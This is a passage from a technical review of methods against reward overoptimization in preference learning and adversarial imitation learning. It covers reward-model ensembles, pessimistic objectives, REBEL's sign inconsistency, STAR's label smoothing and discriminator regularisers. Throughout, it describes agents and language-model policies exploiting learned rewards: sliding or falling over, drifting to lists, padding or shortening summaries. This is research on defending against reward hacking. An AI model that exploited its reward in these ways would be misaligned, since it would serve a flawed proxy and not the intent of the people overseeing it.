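PG-BROIL compares whole returns, which is less pessimistic than taking the minimum reward at every step. Suppose one reward function gives 0 and then 2 over two steps, and another gives 2 and then 0. The return is 2 under both, but the step-by-step minimums add up to 0, which is not the return under either function. Max-min optimisation, which 2026 work compares with an ensemble, also computes returns under one reward function at a time, and seeks the policy with the highest worst-case return.

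Javed and colleagues tested the method on two continuous tasks with very few preferences. In TrashBot, a simulated robot should collect rubbish in a white area and stay out of the grey border. The reward depends on three yes-or-no features (in the white area, in the grey area, picking up rubbish), and the robot learned from only three comparisons of human-driven demonstrations. In a version of Reacher from the DeepMind Control Suite, a two-joint arm should reach a target. This task had five comparisons. None of the demonstrations compared entered a certain round zone, so the preferences did not indicate whether it was good or bad. In the new layouts used for training and testing, the zone sometimes lay between the arm and the target.

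| Policy trained on | TrashBot: rubbish collected | TrashBot: steps in grey area | Reacher: steps in unknown zone | Reacher: steps at target |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single most likely reward | 2.6 | 1.2 | 28.4 | 16.8 |
| Mean of the posterior | 1.6 | 1.2 | 13.5 | 94.5 |
| PG-BROIL | 8.4 | 0.1 | 1.7 | 102.0 |

In TrashBot, the most likely reward had a small positive weight on being in the white area, and Javed and colleagues suspect that the agent trained on it mostly collected reward by staying there. Many other candidates gave the white area a negative weight, so an agent that has to perform acceptably under all of them can't benefit from staying there. In Reacher, the candidates' weights for the unknown zone ranged from −1 to +1, but their mean was positive, so averaging made the zone attractive and only the pessimistic term kept the arm away.

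These results show that hedging can provide a benefit that averaging can't, at least when the candidates include the right explanation. That condition is much easier to meet here than for a cheetah, because the rewards are weighted sums of two or three features that the researchers chose, one of which marks the dangerous zone. A network that takes joint angles as input has no such feature, and five trained copies may not include one that gives the exploit a low reward. The Reacher results also come from only three seeds, with a standard deviation of about 60 steps at the target. For TrashBot, Javed and colleagues report results for the best value of $w$ they tried.

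Too much pessimism also hurt performance. In a navigation task where crossing a grey region was worth +5 on average but carried a 5% chance of losing 500, the policy trained with $w = 0$ had worse average and worst-case returns than the one trained with $w = 0.2$. Javed and colleagues suggest that training becomes unstable because a candidate's extra weight switches on and off abruptly as it enters or leaves the worst group.

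### Lowering the discount factor

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) apply pessimism to neural reward networks on offline Meta-World tasks in *OPRIDE*. They train several reward networks by bootstrapping, with a value network for each, and label the recordings with the mean predicted reward. They then lower the discount factor where the value networks disagree most, so that the predicted future counts for less, rather than subtracting the disagreement from the reward. If the critic predicts a future return of 50, it contributes 49.5 at a discount factor of 0.99 and 35 at a factor of 0.7.

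With ten randomly chosen comparisons per task, this adjustment raised the average normalised score over seven tasks from 46 for a standard offline method to 58. It helped most in bin-picking (32 to 72) and slightly hurt peg insertion (17 to 14). Some of the gain may not come from preventing overoptimization, because a lower discount factor also limits errors in the value estimates that are unrelated to the learned reward.

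*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* instead scores an action by dividing its mean value estimate by one plus a weighted sum of two disagreements, one between value networks and one between simulated annotators. The paper's reason for dividing rather than subtracting is that a positive value stays positive. But dividing a negative value raises it, so a disputed action with an estimate of −10 could score −5 and look better than an undisputed action with the same estimate. Lowering the discount factor has the same defect, which Yang and colleagues avoid by assuming rewards between 0 and 1.

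The main evidence for the division rule is also tabular. In a 10-by-10 grid with three traps that each give a false reward of 4 and a goal that gives 10, the method cut trap visits in the last 100 episodes from about 4,290 to 274. But its average reward per episode was only 1.23. The remaining trap visits alone would give more than that before any penalties, which suggests that the agent seldom reached the goal. It may have visited the traps less often simply because it did very little.

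### When disagreement is the target

Many preference-learning systems use an ensemble without any pessimism. Christiano and colleagues used disagreement between networks to choose which clips people should label, since labels are most informative where the networks differ. *UBP2* (2026) goes further and directs the agent towards uncertain behaviour during preference learning. It uses ensembles for the reward, the physics and the value estimates. For the reward, it separates uncertainty due to missing data from label noise, because exploration can reduce only the former.

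Such a system adds the spread to the mean, whereas a pessimistic one subtracts it. In the earlier example, the mean plus one standard deviation is 1.06 for the familiar action and 2.50 for the disputed one, so the agent tries the disputed action. This helps while a teacher can still label the result and correct the first network, but once the reward is frozen, it leads the agent to the error.

The same system can combine both uses, so their effects need separating. Yang and colleagues choose pairs of recordings for which the value networks disagree about the difference in value. With the lower discount factor already applied, this raised the seven-task average from 58 to 83, a larger gain than the pessimism had given. Choosing pairs by disagreement between reward networks gave 57, no better than random choice. They attribute the difference to where the labels go, because disagreement about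 reward can be large in regions that no good policy would visit.

### Harder tests on language models

Coste and colleagues ran the most thorough test of the combination rules, using Gao and colleagues' setup, where a large gold model stands in for people. They trained five-member ensembles on clean labels and on labels with a 25% error rate. In best-of-$n$ sampling with up to 12,500 answers, the minimum and the variance penalty showed no overoptimization with either set of labels, but averaging led to overoptimization when labels were noisy. Compared with the average single model, ensembles improved the final gold score by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones.

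Overoptimization was harder to prevent in reinforcement learning, where the minimum and the variance penalty reduced it but didn't stop it until Coste and colleagues added a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, which considerably lowered its final score. These results are somewhat optimistic for every method, because Coste and colleagues chose each method's coefficient by its final gold score, which is unavailable when the judges are people.

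They also tracked how much scores for the policy's answers varied across the five reward models. With noisy labels, this variance grew about 2.5-fold when the policy was trained on the mean score, but only about 20% with the variance penalty. So a policy trained on the mean drifts towards answers that the models score differently, and the penalty largely prevents this.

Eisenstein and colleagues reached a less favourable conclusion with human labels. They pretrained five language models from scratch that differed only in random seed, then fine-tuned each into five reward models. The 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on held-out comparisons, but their scores differed much more on answers that one of them had selected as best. Models from the same pretraining run as the selecting model also overrated those answers, while models from other runs scored them significantly lower.

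This makes a shared pretrained model a source of shared errors. On a summarisation task with the largest reward models, best-of-$n$ selection using the mean of five separately pretrained models produced summaries that beat the starting policy's 90% of the time. The rate was 87.3% with five fine-tuned copies of one pretrained model and 85.3% with a single model. The mean was usually the best combination rule or close to it, and the minimum did worse overall, so the advantage Coste and colleagues found for pessimism with noisy labels isn't universal.

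Later work has mostly tried to reduce the computation ensembles need or make their members more varied. *UMM-RM* (2025) reviews several designs, including one network with multiple output layers, small trainable add-ons to a common network, and a single model made by averaging the parameters of several. In one comparison it cites, the add-ons protected better against exploitation than separate output layers did. All these designs start, or can start, from the same pretrained weights, so they save computation but risk more shared errors.

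### Errors that every member shares

Even separately pretrained models shared blind spots. Eisenstein and colleagues identified five exploits that survived because every member of the ensemble rewarded them. A chat assistant trained for helpfulness began to answer in lists. About 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the human comparisons were lists, but the figure rose to roughly 50% after training on the ensemble. Summarisation models trained for quality doubled the length of their summaries and copied longer passages from the source. Those trained for factual accuracy wrote shorter summaries and left out numbers, which reduced the number of claims that could be wrong.

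Their explanation is that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad examples but underestimate it far from the training data. For instance, people slightly preferred longer summaries, and every model continued that trend to lengths absent from the data. Similarly, if a simulated cheetah leans forward in all the clips of fast running, five networks may all learn that leaning is good and give high scores to a cheetah that has fallen on its face.

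The small reward networks common in simulated control start from random weights, so they don't inherit errors from a shared pretrained model, but they still share their labels. The annotators who valued hitting the ball over scoring in Pong would have misled every member of an ensemble. Bootstrapping would not have fixed this, because each resampled set of labels would have contained the same mistake.

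Eisenstein and colleagues recommend uncertainty estimates that explicitly measure distance from the preference data. Such an estimate could flag the fallen cheetah even if all five networks agreed. It would not help with the Pong labels, because the behaviour they wrongly reward is already in the data.

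## Penalties in the reward-learning loss: REBEL and STAR

All the networks in an ensemble minimise the same loss, so a fault in the loss affects every one of them. The Bradley–Terry loss does not account for how the policy will respond to the learned reward, and REBEL adds a penalty to address this. When the labels are few and consistent, the loss also keeps falling as the rewards become more extreme. STAR, a later method, softens the labels to address this and also regularises the policy.

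Chakraborty, Singh and colleagues (2023) argue in *REBEL* that robots need regularised rewards because they lack the pretrained policy that makes a KL penalty work in language models. A language model can safely stay close to that policy because it already writes sensible text, but a simulated walker starts out flailing and should not be kept close to its initial policy.

### A reward that shapes its own data

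In PEBBLE, the online baseline by Lee and colleagues, each learned reward changes the policy, which changes the clips used to train the next reward. The ordinary loss, however, treats the clips as fixed.

Chakraborty and colleagues write the whole dependence as a bilevel problem, meaning one optimisation problem nested inside another:

$$\max_\nu \; \mathbb{E}_{\sigma^1,\sigma^2 \sim \pi^*_\nu}\big[L_\nu\big] \quad \text{where} \quad \pi^*_\nu = \arg\max_\pi V_\nu(\pi)$$

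Here $\nu$ is the reward network's parameters, $L_\nu$ is the log-likelihood of the teacher's labels, and $V_\nu(\pi)$ is the policy's value, its expected discounted return under the learned reward. The outer problem is to find the reward that best predicts the teacher's choices, but the clips the teacher labels come from the policy trained on that same reward in the inner problem. The same formulation appears in PARL, a 2023 policy-alignment framework from an overlapping group of researchers.

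Solving this exactly takes a lot of computation because, before adjusting the reward network, the program would have to calculate how a fully trained policy would change in response and what the teacher would then see.

### From two levels to one penalty

Chakraborty and colleagues avoid the nested calculation by moving the inner condition into the objective. A policy is the best one for the learned reward if its shortfall, $V_\nu(\pi^*_\nu) - V_\nu(\pi)$, is zero. Instead of requiring this exactly, they charge for the shortfall with a weight $\lambda$. In slightly simplified notation:

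$$\max_{\nu,\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{\sigma^1,\sigma^2\sim\pi}\big[L_\nu\big] - \lambda\big(V_\nu(\pi^*_\nu) - V_\nu(\pi)\big)$$

They then assume that the learned reward is never negative. The value $V_\nu(\pi)$ is then at least zero, so dropping it can only lower the objective. What remains is a lower bound:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[L_\nu\big] - \lambda\, V_\nu(\pi^*_\nu)$$

The reward network must now predict the labels while giving as little reward as possible to the policy trained on it. The algorithm uses the current policy in place of $\pi^*_\nu$.

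This bound can be very loose. Suppose the best policy would earn 100 under the learned reward and the current one earns 95. The penalty form penalises the difference of 5, but the lower bound penalises the full 100. As the policy improves on the learned reward, the difference shrinks to zero, but the amount penalised under the bound doesn't. The bound therefore acts as a general penalty on high rewards, whereas the original aim was to account for the policy's response.

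The assumption of non-negative rewards also prevents the network from lowering the value forever by subtracting a constant from the reward, which would otherwise be possible because comparisons don't fix the reward's zero point. The assumption is easy to satisfy, for example by adding 1 to the outputs of a network that range from −1 to 1.

### The sign of the penalty

The derivation penalises a high value, but Chakraborty and colleagues describe the term as having the opposite effect. They call it the "agent preference" and write that it leads to a reward under which the current policy earns a higher return, so that the new reward stays close to the old one. The published versions are also inconsistent with each other.

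| Version of REBEL | Objective as printed | Effect on the current policy's learned return |
| --- | --- | --- |
| December 2023 | Maximise $L + \lambda V$ | Raises it |
| Later version, with the bilevel problem added | Maximise $L + \lambda V$ | Raises it |
| January 2025, lower bound | Maximise $L - \lambda V$ | Lowers it |
| January 2025, final formula | Minimise $L + \lambda V$ | Lowers it, but also fits the labels backwards |

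They can't have run the formula in the last row as written, because it minimises the log-likelihood, which would train the network to prefer the clips that the teacher rejected. A minus sign in front of $L$ would make the formula agree with the lower bound, and the most likely explanation is a misprint. But they still write after the formula that the value will be higher, in the same words that Chakraborty and colleagues used in 2023. The algorithm listing doesn't resolve which sign is right either, because it minimises the lower bound, which the derivation maximises. There seems to be no public code that would show which sign produced the results.

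The confusion may have come from the penalty form, which adds the value of the current policy and subtracts the value of the best one. The verbal description fits the added term, which the lower bound drops.

The sign determines whether training discourages or reinforces exploits. Suppose the cheetah has discovered that sliding on its back earns a high learned reward, and no labelled clip shows sliding. The likelihood $L$ then places no direct constraint on the reward for sliding. With a minus sign, training lowers that reward until the cheetah switches to a behaviour that earns more. With a plus sign, training raises it towards the highest value the network can output, and the cheetah slides more until the teacher sees the sliding and objects.

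The two signs also have different effects on labelled behaviour. Suppose there is a single comparison between two one-step clips, and the policy now behaves as in the preferred one. Let the preferred step have reward $a$ and the rejected step reward $b \ge 0$, and let $P$ be the predicted probability of the teacher's choice. With a minus sign, the objective is $\log P - \lambda a$, which is highest at $b = 0$ and $a = \log\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda}$, or 2.94 for $\lambda = 0.05$. With a plus sign, the best $a$ is infinite, and the learned rewards become even more extreme than they would without a regulariser.

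The minus sign also causes a problem, because the penalty applies to everything the policy does, good or bad. If the cheetah finds an excellent gait that nobody has labelled, the reward for that gait falls too. The policy may then move to another unlabelled behaviour whose reward the penalty hasn't yet reduced, and the process repeats.

This kind of pessimism has a theoretical precedent, though for generative models. In *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization In RLHF*, Liu, Lu and Zhang (2024) choose the best policy against an adversarial reward model, which minimises the preference loss plus a penalty on reward. That supports the minus sign in principle, but it doesn't show that REBEL used it.

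Chakraborty and colleagues justify the plus sign mostly as a way to make the reward learnable. They imagine a robot whose goal is so far away that every early attempt fails, leaving a person with little basis for comparing attempts. A reward that puts the goal halfway would give the robot something it can learn. That seems right, but the robot could stop halfway and collect the learned reward without doing the task. Unless later labels move the halfway goal, a term that helps early learning can create the overoptimization that REBEL is supposed to prevent.

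### What REBEL's results measure

The 2023 version tested one robot, the Walker from the DeepMind Control Suite. REBEL reached a true return of about 900 out of a possible 1,000, compared with about 500 for PEBBLE. Performance improved as Chakraborty and colleagues reduced $\lambda$, but only up to a point, since $\lambda = 0$ gives PEBBLE again. This pattern doesn't show which sign the term has, because a small term of either sign could help.

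The 2025 version reports results on walker and cheetah tasks, with three runs each. The scripted teachers have human-like faults such as mistakes and short-sightedness. The baselines are PEBBLE alone and PEBBLE combined with SURF, a 2022 method that gets more out of the labels by having the reward network label extra pairs of clips and by training on cropped copies of clips. REBEL achieved a higher true return than both baselines. The paper's main claim is an improvement of up to 70% in sample efficiency, which is how much experience the robot needs to reach a given return.

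If more runs give similar curves, the results show that agents learned better with REBEL's loss. They don't show that the loss reduced overoptimization, because Chakraborty and colleagues plot only the true return, and PEBBLE's agent may have stopped at 500 for other reasons.

A better test for overoptimization would save policies throughout training and check whether the learned reward still ranks them in order of true return. Plotting the learned return alongside the true return would not be enough, since the penalty changes the learned return by design. With a minus sign, the learned rewards shrink, so the gap between the two curves could shrink even if the policy exploits the reward as much as before. Repeating the ranking test with $\lambda$ positive, zero and negative would also show which sign works.

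### Reward gaps without a limit

*STAR*, presented by Bai, Zhao and colleagues at NeurIPS 2025, addresses a fault in how the Bradley–Terry loss treats a single comparison. Let $g$ be the gap between the summed rewards of the preferred and rejected clips. The loss is $-\log \mathrm{sigmoid}(g)$, which is 0.127 at a gap of 2, 0.007 at 5 and 0.00005 at 10. A wider gap always lowers the loss, so no finite gap minimises it.

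This problem mostly goes away with plenty of labels from a noisy teacher. If people sometimes choose the other clip when they compare similar pairs, those choices reduce the gap between the clips' predicted rewards. But a large network can fit 100 consistent labels perfectly, after which the loss can fall only if the gaps widen, so the network becomes highly confident from very little evidence.

Bai and colleagues' remedy is label smoothing, an older technique from image classification. Instead of telling the network that the teacher prefers the first clip with probability 1, the program uses $1-\varepsilon$ for that clip and $\varepsilon$ for the other. A tie stays at one half each. The loss for one comparison becomes

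$$-(1-\varepsilon)\log \mathrm{sigmoid}(g) - \varepsilon \log \mathrm{sigmoid}(-g)$$

Its derivative is $\mathrm{sigmoid}(g) - (1-\varepsilon)$, which is zero at

$$g = \log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$$

The best gap is therefore 2.20 for $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and 2.94 for $\varepsilon = 0.05$, the default in STAR. Bai and colleagues call the method "preference margin regularization". The name can mislead, because margin methods in machine learning usually require a minimum gap, while this one discourages gaps above a certain size.

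The smoothed loss rearranges to $-\log \mathrm{sigmoid}(g) + \varepsilon g$, which is the ordinary loss plus a penalty of $\varepsilon$ per unit of gap. This is why the limit has the same form as the one in the REBEL example with a minus sign. However, STAR penalises gaps between labelled clips, wherever the policy is, while REBEL penalises reward along the policy's current path, whether or not that path has been labelled.

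The limit is also weaker than "bounded" suggests, because it applies to each comparison separately. If the teacher prefers B to A and C to B, and nobody compares A with C, the ideal gap between A and C is 5.89. A long chain of comparisons can still spread the rewards widely.

### A critic that uses only stored actions

The second half of STAR deals with value estimates. A critic normally learns from its own value estimate for the policy's next action. If that action has never been tried and the critic overestimates its value, the error spreads back to the estimates for earlier states.

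Bai and colleagues train an extra, conservative critic $Q_\xi$ alongside the ordinary one. It updates in three steps:

1. It takes a recorded transition from the agent's memory, including the action that the agent really took next.
2. It estimates the future return with a soft maximum over recorded actions.
3. It adds the learned reward for the current step and moves its prediction towards the total.

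A temperature controls how soft the maximum is. If the recorded actions in similar states are worth 10, 12 and 20, the estimate lies between their average of 14 (high temperature) and their maximum of 20 (low temperature). An untried action does not directly affect the estimate, even if the ordinary critic assigns it a value of 50.

The conservative critic then defines a reference policy $\hat\pi$, which chooses actions with probability proportional to $\exp Q_\xi(s,a)$, and a KL penalty draws the trained policy towards it. Written out, the penalty is

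$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\hat\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[\log \pi(a|s)] - \mathbb{E}_\pi[Q_\xi(s,a)] + \log Z(s)$$

where $Z(s)$ makes the reference probabilities sum to one and doesn't depend on $\pi$. Reducing the penalty therefore means choosing actions that the conservative critic also values, with some randomness left over. (As printed, the objective adds this penalty to something the policy maximises, which would drive the policy away from the reference. Unlike in REBEL, the surrounding text makes the intended sign clear.)

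Bai and colleagues prove that, with finitely many states and actions, the conservative values never exceed the ordinary optimal ones, and that the two are equal once the agent has tried every action in every state. The proof doesn't cover continuous torques, where the reference policy assigns probabilities to all actions, including untried ones for which $Q_\xi$ is extrapolating. STAR's version for discrete actions is safer because its reference policy can choose only from recorded actions.

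The theorem also uses the same reward on both sides. If the learned reward overrates sliding and the cheetah has already slid a thousand times, the replay buffer contains many examples of sliding, and the conservative critic assigns it a high value. The critic's conservatism applies to actions the agent hasn't tried, so it offers little protection against a wrong reward for things the agent does often.

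### Eighteen tasks and an ablation

Bai and colleagues tested STAR on 18 tasks, with five runs each. Six are online tasks, three from the DeepMind Control Suite and three from Meta-World, and use a scripted teacher that makes no mistakes. These tasks use between 100 labels, for Cheetah Run, and 4,000, for Sweep Into, where a robot arm pushes an object into a hole. The other twelve tasks use fixed recordings with human labels. Eight are from D4RL, where good scores are weaker evidence about the reward, and four are from Robosuite.

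The main competing method in the online setting is MRN (2022), which, like REBEL, treats reward learning as a bilevel problem. It came from a group that included two of STAR's authors. The scores below are fractions of SAC's score with the true reward.

| Method | DeepMind Control | Meta-World | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SURF | 0.550 | 0.309 | 0.430 |
| PEBBLE | 0.704 | 0.358 | 0.531 |
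| MRN | 0.781 | 0.614 | 0.698 |
| STAR | 0.881 | 1.000 | 0.941 |

STAR's average is 34.8% higher than MRN's. A score of 1.000 means that STAR matched SAC, but it doesn't mean that STAR solved the tasks. In the ablation below, it opened the window in only 65% of attempts. SURF scored below PEBBLE here but above it in Chakraborty and colleagues' experiments. The tasks and label budgets differ, but the reversal is a reason to give little weight to a single paper's win over either baseline.

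The ablation is more informative, because it separates the two parts of STAR.

| Task | Neither part | Smoothing only | Policy penalty only | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cheetah Run (return) | 491.5 | 579.7 | 609.2 | 713.5 |
| Window Open (success, %) | 10.0 | 41.2 | 50.0 | 65.0 |
| Sweep Into (success, %) | 41.6 | 51.4 | 59.7 | 81.2 |

Smoothing and the policy penalty each helped on their own, and the two together did best. All methods used ensembles of three reward networks, so smoothing helped beyond what the ensemble provided. The policy penalty helped more than smoothing on every task, so a sizeable part of STAR's advantage comes from better value estimates and better use of stored experience, which could help even if the reward were correct. The comparison gives averages without their spread, so the smaller differences are less certain.

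Varying $\varepsilon$ gives better evidence that smoothing reduces overfitting. Even $\varepsilon = 0.01$ improved results noticeably, while very large values hurt them. Tasks with few labels did best with more smoothing, while Quadruped Walk and Sweep Into, which had at least 1,000 labels, did best with less. We would expect this pattern if smoothing corrects overfitting, because extra labels would leave less of it to correct.

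### How accurate was the reward?

Bai and colleagues compared the learned reward with the true one directly, which most papers don't do. They ran a STAR-trained policy on Cheetah Run and Window Open and plotted both rewards at each time step. The learned reward followed the true reward more closely with smoothing, and fluctuated more and drifted away without it.

This is good evidence that smoothing improves the reward on behaviour the agent actually shows, but it is a weaker test for exploits. The plots have no error figure, and using trajectories from an agent trained with STAR may favour the reward trained alongside that agent. The plots also don't show how either reward scores strange behaviour that a stronger optimiser or a new agent might find.

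A second measurement on Cheetah Run compares the critic's predictions with the true discounted return. The critic overestimated this return by 32% in SURF, 25% in MRN and 7% in STAR. These figures may combine two errors, because the predictions depend on both the critic and the learned reward. The critic may predict the learned return inaccurately, or it may predict it perfectly while the learned reward differs from the true one. Smoothing also tends to shrink the rewards, which could lower the estimate without making it better at distinguishing good behaviour from bad. Comparing the critic's predictions with the learned return, and then the learned return with the true return, would separate the two errors.

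In additional experiments with discrete actions, on box-pushing puzzles and simulated building tasks, some baselines got worse as training continued, which may be a sign of overoptimization. Bai and colleagues attribute the decline to randomness in difficult tasks. They may be right, but nobody can check that without the learned return.

STAR also trained simulated robots to perform four new behaviours, including a hopper's backflip and a cheetah's prowl, using 50 human comparisons for each. These behaviours have no true reward, so the evidence consists of videos. The videos show that STAR can learn from a small number of human labels, but they don't show whether an agent trained without the regularisers would have failed.

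### Behaviour outside the labels

Smoothing limits the network's confidence about pairs that the teacher has compared. It adds no term for behaviour absent from those pairs, so it can't make the network rank that behaviour correctly.

Suppose the reward is a multiple $w$ of how far the cheetah leans forward, summed over a clip. In the only comparison, the cheetah leans one unit more in the preferred clip than in the rejected one. Minimising the ordinary loss increases $w$ without limit, while smoothing with $\varepsilon = 0.05$ stops it at 2.94. A cheetah that has fallen on its face might lean five units more than in the rejected clip and so score 14.7 more, five times the preferred clip's advantage. Smoothing shrinks every difference in reward by the same factor, so an agent still does best by falling over.

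In real networks, which have many features, smoothing can change the shape of the reward as well as its size. Once forward speed alone produces a reward gap of 2.94 between two clips, also using some accidental detail of the clips doesn't reduce the loss further. This may be why the smoothed rewards followed the true ones more closely. Smoothing can't help when the accidental detail and the intended behaviour always appear together, as leaning and speed do here, because the labels fit both explanations equally well.

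The limit can also be small compared with what the network can output. In STAR's online experiments, each step's reward lies between −1 and 1 and a clip has 50 steps, so a gap of 2.94 between two clips averages about 0.06 per step. The network could still output 1 at every step of some unlabelled behaviour. That would total 50 over 50 steps, about seventeen times the gap that smoothing allows between two labelled clips.

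## Regularising the discriminator in adversarial imitation learning

With preference labels, the reward for a simulated cheetah that has fallen over can stay wrong until a teacher happens to compare a clip of one. Adversarial imitation learning needs only demonstrations. It labels everything the agent does as "not expert" and keeps retraining the reward network, or discriminator, on those labels, so an exploit can lose its reward soon after the agent finds it. But the agent has to learn from a reward that keeps changing, and if the discriminator gets too good at telling the agent from the expert, the reward gives the agent no useful signal.

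### The GAIL loop

Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, introduced the standard version, GAIL. It trains the policy alongside a discriminator, a network $D(s,a)$ that estimates the probability that a state and action came from the expert. (In their own notation, $D$ is the probability that they came from the agent.) Each round has three steps:

1. The current policy acts in the simulator and produces recordings.
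2. The discriminator takes a training step to lower its classification loss, $-\mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}[\log D] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\log(1-D)]$.
3. The policy takes a reinforcement learning step with the reward $-\log(1-D(s,a))$, which is high where the behaviour looks like the expert's.

GAIL's policy step limits the KL divergence between the old and new policies, so a single noisy update can't move the policy far. On most MuJoCo tasks, GAIL almost always reached at least 70% of the expert's performance. On Humanoid, it matched the expert with every amount of data tested, while behavioural cloning (predicting the expert's actions by supervised learning) never got above 60%.

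Ho and Ermon also prove that the penalty on the learned reward determines what the policy matches. With no penalty, the best policy reproduces the expert's occupancy measure exactly. This is a bad target when the set of recordings is finite, because the policy then can't visit any state missing from them, including states the expert would have reached with more time. GAIL's penalty replaces exact matching with minimising the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a distance that stays finite even when the two occupancy measures don't overlap. Without overlap, however, the distance is at its maximum, and moving the policy slightly closer to the expert doesn't reduce it.

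### A discriminator that separates perfectly

For a fixed policy, the best possible discriminator has the log-odds, or logit,

$$\log\frac{D(s,a)}{1-D(s,a)} = \log\frac{\rho_E(s,a)}{\rho^\pi(s,a)}$$

where $\rho_E$ is the expert's occupancy measure. (Other methods use discriminators just to estimate this ratio.) At the start of training the expert runs and the agent flails, so a large network can classify every step correctly. Suppose its logit is −12 when the cheetah lies still and −10 when it takes a clumsy step forward. GAIL's rewards are then 0.000006 and 0.000045, which gives the agent almost no reason to prefer the step. *Feature-Based vs. GAN-Based Learning from Demonstrations* (2025) describes this as discriminator saturation.

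Using the logit itself as the reward keeps the difference of 2. But the network already classifies both behaviours correctly, so the loss barely constrains which one scores higher. The agent may therefore be optimising a difference that only reflects how the network happens to extrapolate.

The discriminator can also tell the expert's recordings from the agent's by a detail unrelated to the task. If the expert's torques are smooth and the agent's are jittery, jitter alone is enough to distinguish them, and the agent can raise its reward by standing still.

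A discriminator that hasn't saturated can still be a poor reward. In *KlaskTron-IL* (2026), a benchmark based on a peg-and-ball game, GAIL's discriminator was only 55–60% accurate, and its loss of about 0.68 was close to the 0.69 expected from random guessing. Training was numerically stable, but the agent played badly. The logit fell steadily with distance from the ball, so the reward favoured staying near the ball, which is only part of playing well.

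### What each regulariser limits

The gradient penalty adds this term to the discriminator's loss:

$$\lambda\big(\|\nabla f(\hat x)\|_2 - k\big)^2, \qquad \hat x = \epsilon\, x_E + (1-\epsilon)\, x_\pi$$

Here $f$ is the logit, $x_E$ and $x_\pi$ are an expert sample and an agent sample, and $\epsilon$ is a random number between 0 and 1, so the penalty acts on points between the two samples. The target slope $k$ is usually 0, which penalises any slope, or 1, which penalises slopes far from 1.

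Suppose the expert runs at speed 5 and the agent at speed 1. Without a penalty, the discriminator's logit can be flat from speed 1 to 4.9 and then jump. If a penalty keeps the slope near 1, the logit rises by about 4 between the two speeds, and every gain in speed earns the agent more reward.

| Regulariser | What it does | What it limits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient penalty | Adds the term above to the loss | Slope between agent and expert samples |
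| Spectral normalisation | Divides each weight matrix by its largest singular value | Slope everywhere |
| Weight decay | Shrinks the weights at every update | Size of the weights, and so indirectly the slope |
| Dropout | Switches off random inputs and hidden units | Reliance on any one feature |
| Input noise | Adds random noise to expert and agent samples | Use of differences smaller than the noise |
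| Information bottleneck | Passes the input through a noisy code | Amount of information available for classification |

Adding noise to the discriminator's inputs makes its logit less steep. If some measurement is 1 for the expert and 0 for the agent, and both get Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, the optimal discriminator's logit is $(x-\tfrac12)/\sigma^2$. Its slope is 100 for $\sigma = 0.1$ and 1 for $\sigma = 1$.

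In the *Variational Discriminator Bottleneck* (2018), an encoder turns the input $X$ into a random code $Z$, and training keeps the mutual information $I(X,Z)$ below a chosen limit. This pushes the network towards the features that best separate expert from agent. Those aren't necessarily the features that matter, so information about jitter could still pass through the bottleneck.

Smoothing the discriminator can make imitation worse. *DecompGAIL* (2025) tested gradient penalties on simulated drivers and found that they modestly improved a plain GAIL-style baseline but made the paper's own, better method less realistic overall. The paper's explanation is that collisions and leaving the road have sharp boundaries, which a smooth discriminator blurs. The boundary between a robot's foot touching the ground and just missing it could pose the same problem.

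Limiting the size of the reward doesn't limit its slope. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Benefits of Regularization*, analyse a squared penalty on the reward, with strength $\alpha$, combined with a KL penalty on the policy. If expert and agent data have equal weight in the squared penalty, and nothing else restricts the reward, the best reward for a fixed policy is

$$r = \frac{2}{\alpha}\cdot\frac{\rho_E - \rho^\pi}{\rho_E + \rho^\pi}$$

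It always lies between $-2/\alpha$ and $2/\alpha$. But where the expert never goes, it equals $-2/\alpha$ whatever the agent does, so it is as flat there as a saturated discriminator.

The two penalties reduce the amount of data needed. Zhou and colleagues prove an error bound that shrinks like $1/K + 1/N$ for $K$ training episodes and $N$ demonstrations. Comparable general bounds shrink like one over the square root of the amount of data, so halving the error would take four times the data instead of twice. The bound applies to the regularised objective, so a policy could meet it and still fall short of the expert's true return if the penalties are strong.

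### Half a million agents

Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021), in *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, ran by far the largest comparison. They trained more than 500,000 agents on ten continuous-control tasks and varied over 50 design choices, including seven discriminator regularisers. Five were Gym locomotion tasks, and the other five used a simulated five-fingered hand to turn a pen, open a door or hammer a nail. The door and hammer tasks each had two versions, one with demonstrations from a trained agent and one with human demonstrations.

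Orsini and colleagues trained each agent with a random combination of settings and scored it by its average true return over training. They compared regularisers by the 95th percentile of these scores, which is roughly what the best of 13 random tries would reach.

Spectral normalisation did best overall. The gradient penalty, dropout and weight decay were only slightly worse and about equal to one another. The paper describes this as surprising, given no known earlier use of dropout or weight decay in adversarial imitation learning. Dropout worked best at the unusually high rates of 50% for inputs and 75% for hidden units. Regularisers mattered on Humanoid and the hand tasks, but made little or no difference on HalfCheetah, Hopper, Walker2d and Ant once the other settings were good.

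This contradicts *Lipschitzness Is All You Need To Tame Off-policy Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Blondé, Strasser and Kalousis, 2020), which called a limit on the reward's slope a *sine qua non*. Orsini and colleagues point out that the earlier study used a single configuration. In their runs, the best learning rate for an unregularised discriminator was 100 to 300 times lower than the policy's, and they suspect that slow learning itself regularises the discriminator. A slowly trained discriminator may well have gentle slopes too. In that case the explicit penalty is unnecessary, but Blondé and colleagues could still be right that the reward has to be smooth.

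Regularisers helped more with human demonstrations than with synthetic ones, and smaller discriminators with lower learning rates worked better. Giving the discriminator actions as well as states helped with most synthetic demonstrations but hurt with human ones. The best reward was the logit for synthetic data and $-\log(1-D)$ for human data. The best regulariser on both tasks with human demonstrations was PUGAIL, a loss that assumes some of the agent's behaviour is already as good as the expert's.

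Part of the reason is that an agent may be unable to match a person exactly. The human demonstrators could pause to think and end an episode when they chose, while the agent always had to act for 200 steps. A discriminator can keep using such differences indefinitely to tell the two apart without the agent learning anything. This evidence comes from only two environments, though, and some of the hammer demonstrations may have been failures.

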